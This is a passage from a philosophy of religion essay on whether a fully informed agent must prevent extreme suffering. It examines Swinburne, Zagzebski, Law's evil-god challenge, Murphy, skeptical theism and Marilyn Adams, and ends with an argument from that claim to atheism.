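Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, thinks that God's goodness follows from God's knowledge and freedom. Bowen (2012), in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, quotes an earlier book in which Swinburne calls this connection logically necessary. The version in Swinburne (2022), *God's Moral Goodness*, goes roughly like this:

1. An omniscient being knows which actions are morally good, which are bad, and which are better than others.
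2. Anyone who believes that an action is good has some motivation to do it, and anyone who believes that one action is better than another has more motivation to do the better one.
3. Humans sometimes do what they believe is bad because they have non-rational inclinations they didn't choose. An omnipotent being has no such inclinations.
4. So it always does the best action when there is one.

If several actions tie for best, God does one of them. Sometimes there is no best action, and then God does something good. For example, Swinburne thinks stars are good, so however many God made, making more would have been better. But the test choice has a best option, so Swinburne's God would save the million unless letting them suffer was the only possible way to achieve some comparable good.

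Moral knowledge motivates this God. None of the four steps requires God to know how agony feels, so the argument derives God's goodness differently from the strong claim.

The first step requires that there be moral truths for God to know. Swinburne (2008), in *What Difference Does God Make to Morality?*, argues that such truths exist whether or not God does. If Mackie was right that there are no objective values, an omniscient being would have no moral knowledge to act on. If Street is right that an agent's reasons follow from the values it already has, a being without any unchosen inclinations might have no values to start from.

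The second step is a stronger form of internalism than most internalists defend, since it requires motivation to increase with how good the action seems. An externalist can grant that God knows every moral truth and ask why God would care. The third step makes this question harder to answer, because on Hume's view benevolence is an unchosen inclination, just as greed is. A being with neither would not be tempted to let the million suffer, but it would also have no motive to help them.

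### Feeling what every creature feels

In *Omnisubjectivity*, Linda Zagzebski argues that an omniscient being must also know what every experience is like for the creature that has it. She calls this perfect grasp of every conscious being's first-person perspective "omnisubjectivity". In the thought experiment she uses, Mary's experience changes when she leaves her black-and-white room, and a being that couldn't tell how the two experiences differ would not know everything.

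Zagzebski adapts another example from the philosopher John Perry. A shopper sees a woman in a mirror trailing sugar from a torn sack, then realises she is that woman. She becomes embarrassed and starts to clean up. To know what has changed for her, God must grasp the difference between thinking "she is making a mess" and thinking "I am making a mess".

In this paper, Zagzebski models God's knowledge on empathy. Someone who empathises with a grieving friend takes up the friend's perspective and feels a copy of the grief, but knows it is a copy. God would do this perfectly with every conscious state of every creature. Zagzebski thinks a copy of an emotion is itself an emotion, and a copy of a sensation is at least very like a sensation, so God would feel the agony of each of the million at full strength. But a copy of a judgement or choice is not itself a judgement or choice, so God would feel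 Caligula's delight in Job's suffering without approving of the torture or choosing it.

This keeps God from becoming a sadist, but it is hard to reconcile with Gularte's argument that no sadist could fully understand his victim. Suppose God copies Job's suffering, at strength 8, and Caligula's delight, at strength 3. If delight always dilutes suffering in a unified mind, God feels a net unpleasantness of 5, which matches neither man's experience. The same would happen whenever anyone was happy while someone else suffered. So if Gularte is right about how feelings combine, a unified God can't be omnisubjective. If he can be, then one mind can hold both agony and delight at full strength, and perhaps Caligula's could too. Zagzebski could reply that God keeps the feelings apart by knowing whose they are, but Caligula also knows that the agony is Job's, so the same reply would apply to him.

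Zagzebski (2026), in *Divine Consciousness of Human Consciousness*, gives up the empathy model because she thinks God knows things directly, not through copies. She considers Robert Adams's proposal that God is a second subject of every creature's experiences. Adams thought God could have a frightened person's feeling of fear without being afraid, since God knows what will happen. Zagzebski finds this harder to accept for hatred. Cain's hatred is directed at Abel, so a second subject of it would apparently hate Abel too.

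Zagzebski's main objection is that two separate subjects can't share exactly the same conscious state. She suggests instead that God and the creature are a single joint subject, though she isn't yet willing to endorse it. God would then share Cain's hatred and even his intention to kill. She doubts that sharing these states makes God more responsible for evil than traditional theology does, since it already holds that nothing happens without God's permission. But the idea makes the challenge to the strong claim vivid, because God would be in agony with each of the million and still allow the suffering to continue.

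Swinburne argues that God can know what pain is like without feeling it. He imagines a laboratory making an exact physical duplicate of someone who has seen colours. Swinburne says that even if the duplicate was then made blind, he would know what colour is, because he would recognise it if he could see. God could know pain in the same way. Swinburne compares God to a good doctor, who has compassion for her patients without having their pains. He does think that God suffered as Christ on the cross, and that this was good partly because God shared what he imposes on others, as a king might go hungry with his people during a just war.

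Being able to recognise an experience is a fairly modest kind of knowledge. Gularte's Mary could still recognise blue after forgetting what it looks like, but she no longer fully understood it. By that standard, Swinburne's God isn't fully informed about agony, so the strong claim applies to Zagzebski's God but not to his.

### An evil god

Stephen Law (2010), in *The evil-god challenge*, asks why it is much more reasonable to believe in an all-knowing, all-powerful and all-good god than in one who is equally knowing and powerful but completely evil. Most people would say that the world contains too much good for an evil god to have made it, but theists' explanations of why a good God allows evil can be reversed to explain why an evil god allows good. For example, an evil god might give people free will because cruelty is worse when they choose it, and let them love their children so that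 they fear losing them. Collins, in *The evil-god challenge: extended and defended*, argues that a believer in such a god, or "diabolist", can parody many more of the theist's replies.

*Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018) answers Law by disputing his assumption that belief in an evil god is unreasonable. Law bases this assumption on the amount of good in the world, but if we can't tell what reasons an evil god might have for allowing good things, their existence may not be evidence against such a god. This reply blocks Law's argument, though theists who accept it lose the most popular reason for dismissing an evil god.

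Swinburne argues more directly that an omniscient and perfectly free being couldn't be evil, because a being that knew torture was bad, and had no irrational inclinations, would have no motive to torture anyone. Martin (1985), in *The Coherence of the Hypothesis of an Omnipotent, Omniscient, Free and Perfectly Evil Being*, defends the opposite view. An externalist will side with Martin, because if externalism is true, a being could know which action was worst and choose it for that reason. Swinburne could ask where a perfectly free being would get such a perverse aim, but unless moral knowledge motivates by itself, it is just as unclear where a good God would get his aims.

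An evil god would be like Caligula with unlimited power. Law doesn't need to show that such a god is possible, because he is asking whether belief in a good god is more reasonable than belief in an evil one. But if an evil god is possible and can fully understand his victims, the strong claim is false.

### Reasons that God may ignore

Mark Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, raises a different objection to Swinburne's derivation. He concedes that if there were truths about what God morally ought to do, God would know them and the derivation would succeed. But he thinks there are no such truths, because the moral requirements that bind humans don't bind God.

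Murphy distinguishes requiring reasons from justifying reasons. An agent must act on a requiring reason unless it has some reason not to. Someone who sees a toddler face down in a pond, for example, needs a good excuse for walking past. A justifying reason makes an action rational, but an agent needs no excuse for ignoring it. The pleasure of swimming is a reason to go to the beach, but nobody needs an excuse for staying home. Murphy thinks the welfare of creatures gives God only justifying reasons.

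Murphy's main argument is that the usual explanations of why we must care about others don't apply to God. Hobbesians appeal to our vulnerability and dependence on one another, Humeans to our psychological dispositions, Kantians to the fact that each of us is only one person among others, and Aristotelians to what counts as excellence in members of our species. God is not vulnerable, has no human psychology, isn't just one person among others, and belongs to no species. Murphy thinks the claim that creatures' value gives every rational agent a requiring reason to help them is controversial in general and especially implausible for God, whom he regards as the source of whatever value creatures have.

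Swinburne (2023), in *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"*, thinks that being the source of creatures' existence makes God more responsible for them, not less. He argues that parents have duties to their children despite being only a small part of the cause of their existence, so God, who is much more fully the cause, must owe those children more. This is persuasive if God is under the same kind of requirement as parents, which Murphy denies. Swinburne also argues that promoting the welfare of creatures is part of what "morally good" means. Murphy can accept this and still deny that a perfect being must be morally good. He compares moral goodness to speed, which is an excellence only in beings that occupy a limited space and have to move from one place to another.

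*Murphy's Anselmian theism and the problem of evil* makes a different objection. Even if God is permitted but not required to help, he may be more strongly motivated to help than to do anything else, and a perfectly free being will then help. This seems reasonable in the test choice, where God could benefit the million and would have nothing to lose. Murphy could answer that if God needs no reason not to help the million, we can't predict that he will.

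Murphy also holds that God never intends evil, even as a means. He compares God to someone who drinks a second cup of coffee, knowing that it will keep her awake, and decides to use the time to work. She makes use of her sleeplessness, but she didn't drink the coffee to cause it. So Murphy's God could know everything about the agony of the million, wish them no harm, and let it happen without any reason. This contradicts the strong claim. The reason claim remains true in a weak sense, because God does have a reason to help, which he may ignore without being irrational. Murphy's view may not excuse other well-informed agents, since even an archangel would still be one agent among others.

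### Permitting horrors for a reason

Most theists think God has a reason for allowing terrible suffering, and a theodicy is an attempt to state it. Swinburne holds that God may permit an evil only if he has the right to do so and permitting it is logically necessary for a comparable good. A surgeon without anaesthetics may cause a patient great pain because amputating his leg is the only way she can save his life. An omnipotent being could heal the leg, so it can't justify the pain in the same way.

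Swinburne puts most emphasis on the good of having a free choice between good and evil, with very important consequences, through which people form their characters. He thinks it is logically impossible to give people this freedom and also guarantee that they will never misuse it. He adds that God owes every human being a life that is good on balance, and can make up after death for a terrible life on earth.

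On Swinburne's view, not even God can be certain how someone will freely choose, so God isn't fully informed before a torturer decides. That doesn't excuse God from the strong claim once the torture begins, because he then knows about it and could stop it. If God stopped all torture after an hour, people would still have very serious choices to make, so Swinburne has to explain why they need the power to inflict years of agony. He says a God who really trusted people would give them choices of "enormous importance", which explains why the consequences must be serious but not why they must be so extreme.

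Swinburne concedes in the 2022 paper that he knows of no argument that a universe without anything bad, whose inhabitants were programmed to do good, would be worse than ours. So he treats the two kinds of universe as equally good and puts the probability that God would create ours at one half. He has already counted the badness of the agony in reaching this verdict, so he can say that God opposes the agony. But an agent that satisfied the Priority premise wouldn't consider the two universes equally good.

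Much of the work by sceptical theists responds to an example that William Rowe gave in 1979. Lightning starts a forest fire, and a fawn is badly burned and lies in agony for several days before it dies. Rowe could think of no good that would require this, and he concluded that there probably wasn't one. Sceptical theists such as Stephen Wykstra don't claim to know God's reasons, but they reply that we shouldn't expect to see them even if he has them. A beginner at chess can't infer that a grandmaster's sacrifice is pointless just because he doesn't see the point of it.

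A common objection is that this would leave us unable to decide what to do. If there may be a hidden reason to let the fawn suffer, a hiker who finds it can't be confident that helping it is for the best. Sceptical theists usually answer that the hiker should act on the reasons she knows about. On this view, full information could lead an agent to allow suffering it would otherwise have prevented, contrary to the strong claim. The hiker helps because she knows of no reason to leave the fawn in agony, but a being that knew everything might see such a reason and leave it there.

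Marilyn McCord Adams, an American philosopher and Episcopal priest, thought that many theodicies set too low a standard for God's goodness. In *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God*, a 1989 article that she later expanded into a book, she defined horrendous evils as those that give us reason to doubt whether the life of anyone who suffers or commits them could be a great good to that person on the whole. Her examples include slow starvation and torture intended to destroy someone's personality. She argued that God must make each victim's life a great good to that victim, and that benefits to other people or to the world in general can't show that God was good to the victim. By this standard, the hundred billion excellent lives in Future B would do nothing to justify the agony of the million.

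Adams, borrowing a term from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, also required God to *defeat* horrors within the victim's life. An evil is defeated when it becomes part of a whole that is better for including it, as an ugly patch of paint can contribute to a beautiful picture. Outweighing an evil only requires enough good to make up for it, as a large inheritance might make up for a miserable month. A happy afterlife could outweigh years of torture without defeating them. Dax Cowart didn't think his agony had even been outweighed, since he denied that his later happiness could compensate for his treatment.

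Adams thought only an intimate relationship with God could defeat horrors. Victims might come to see their agony as something they had shared with the crucified Christ, and no longer wish it out of their lives. Adams presented this as God's way of being good to them, not as his reason for permitting the horrors. Her standard is so demanding that no ordinary agent who let the million suffer could meet it. But she believed that an omniscient and perfectly good being had permitted horrors.

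### From the strong claim to atheism

Theists who accept any of these defences have to reject the strong claim, because it leads quickly to atheism:

1. Any fully informed agent who can prevent extreme suffering does prevent it.
2. Extreme suffering has happened.
3. If there is an omniscient and omnipotent God, he was fully informed about this suffering and could have prevented it.
4. So there is no such God.

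The argument is valid, and nobody can reasonably deny the second premise. Some theists reject the third, such as process theologians, who believe that God can persuade creatures but not override them. If full information requires feeling the agony, Swinburne could say that God lacks full information because God has never felt most of that agony. Everyone else who believes in God must reject the first premise, which is the strong claim.

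This argument is much more ambitious than Rowe's. Rowe holds that an omniscient, *wholly good* being would prevent intense suffering unless that would mean losing a greater good or permitting something equally bad or worse. The strong claim has no such exception. Because it doesn't mention goodness, it also rules out Law's evil god and any omnipotent, fully informed being that doesn't care.

Many atheists would therefore also reject the strong claim. An atheist who agrees with Rowe that a great enough good could justify agony, but thinks no such good exists in the fawn's case, already accepts that a fully informed agent could let agony happen. A merely possible justification is enough to refute the strong claim. Alvin Plantinga's "defence", unlike a theodicy, aims only to show that God and evil could exist together. If a defence succeeds for extreme suffering, and the God it describes is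 fully informed, the strong claim is false even if there is no God.

A defender could make the weaker claim that fully informed agents prevent extreme suffering unless permitting it is necessary for some comparable good. Swinburne's God satisfies this version, though Murphy's may not. But the defender would then have to give up the Priority premise, and Rowe and the theists would disagree about whether the fawn's agony was necessary for such a good.
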